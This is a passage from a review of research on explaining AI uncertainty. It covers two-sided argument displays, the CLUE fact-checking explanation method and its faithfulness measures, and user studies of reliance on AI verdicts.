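The two-sided text may have made readers more cautious. They accepted the fewest wrong answers of any group, but also fewer right ones than readers of the trace. This would suit a user for whom accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. The text could also make people who know the subject doubt themselves. When participants said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 61.5% of answers correctly with the two-sided text and 80.0% when they saw only the answer, though these percentages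 come from very few cases.

A second model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments from the problem and R1's answer, and was prompted to give reasons against every answer. A reader would therefore be mistaken to take the arguments as a sign that R1 was unsure. In the published example, R1 had correctly solved an integral, and V3 listed mistakes that someone *could* make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without finding any in R1's work. The arguments can still help if V3 argues more convincingly against wrong answers than against right ones.

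### Explaining doubt through conflicting evidence

CLUE, a method from Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, tries to connect the reasons in the text to the model's own uncertainty. The model receives a claim and two pieces of evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. CLUE then works as follows:

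1. The software computes the entropy $u$ of the model's probabilities for the three verdicts, with the same formula that semantic entropy applies to groups of answers.
2. It looks at which words in the claim and the evidence are linked by attention, using the part of the last layer that matters most for the verdict. It groups strongly linked words into pairs of passages and scores each pair's importance.
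3. Another model, GPT-4o, labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. The three most important pairs go into a prompt, and the original model writes its verdict and explains how these agreements and conflicts affect its certainty.

A variant also steers the model's attention towards the chosen passages while it writes.

To test whether the explanations are faithful, the researchers inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input and measured how much the model's uncertainty changed:

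$$\Delta u = |u(X) - u(X')|$$

Here $X$ is the original input and $X'$ is the altered one. They also recorded whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. A faithful explanation should mention the words that changed the uncertainty a lot more often than those that hardly mattered. The score is the correlation between the two:

$$r = \frac{\overline{\Delta u}_{\text{mentioned}} - \overline{\Delta u}_{\text{not mentioned}}}{s}\,\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

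where the bars are averages, $s$ is the standard deviation of $\Delta u$ and $q$ is the share of inserted words that the explanation mentions.

When a prompt only asked for the sources of uncertainty, the correlation was negative for all three models and both datasets, from −0.03 to −0.13. These explanations were slightly more likely to mention words that made little difference. The correlation was 0.005 to 0.089 with CLUE and 0.020 to 0.102 with steering.

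CLUE improves on a plain request, but the link between the words an explanation mentions and their effect on the model's uncertainty remains very weak. If an explanation mentions half of the inserted words, a correlation of 0.10 means that those words changed the uncertainty by only 0.2 standard deviations more than the others. The test also ignores the direction of the change, so an explanation could get credit for mentioning a word even if it said the word made the model more certain when it actually made the model less certain. Even with steering, the explanations covered at most 44% of the passage pairs they were supposed to discuss.

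Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from the plain prompt and one from each of CLUE's two versions. The paper reports that CLUE came first 67–78% of the time, about twice as often as the plain prompt. But this figure seems to combine both versions, and one of the two would come first 67% of the time by chance. The figure was 73% for helpfulness, a modest preference, and 68% for overall quality, almost exactly chance.

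Readers slightly preferred the unsteered version, although the steered one was more faithful. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) therefore treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities of an explanation.

### Do explanations of uncertainty help readers?

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested CLUE's explanations with 208 people. Each person saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two evidence documents they could open. For each claim, they decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group read CLUE's explanations of the uncertainty, another read ordinary explanations of the verdict, and a third saw only the verdict and the percentage. The researchers lightly edited some explanations, for example when CLUE had failed to explain the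 certainty.

| Measure | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | Verdict and percentage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Helpfulness of the explanation (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| Opened all evidence documents | 55% | 57% | 83% |

People found explanations of uncertainty more helpful than a verdict with a percentage, but they found ordinary explanations just as helpful. They may therefore simply prefer to have an explanation, whether or not it covers uncertainty. Neither kind of explanation measurably changed how often people relied on right or wrong verdicts.

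The study's design made it hard for explanations of uncertainty to improve participants' decisions. The researchers chose claims so that the AI's verdicts were right and wrong equally often, whether its certainty was high or low. Neither the certainty percentage nor a perfect account of its source could therefore indicate which verdicts were wrong. An explanation could help only by revealing a mistake in how the AI had read the evidence, and some participants reported spotting errors in its logic this way.

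One example shows how difficult these explanations can be to interpret. The claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model correctly judged this false, but with only 31% certainty. One piece of evidence was a headline denying that a professor had said windmills would "never generate" that much energy. The explanation listed agreement between the quoted words and the claim as a reason for lower certainty. If the model's uncertainty did depend on that agreement, the explanation is faithful and reveals that the model misread the headline. But a reader may just find it odd, and one participant called some of the explanations contradictory and confusing.

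Participants relied most on the evidence, which they said they had used in 68% of their decisions. Showing the documents on the same page probably encouraged this, since far fewer people in other studies follow links. Both kinds of explanation reduced the share of people who opened every document, much as step-by-step displays of uncertainty reduced the use of links in the medical-question experiment. Reliance did not get worse here, so some of the skipped reading may have been unnecessary. But readers who skip the documents cannot notice when an explanation misdescribes the documents.
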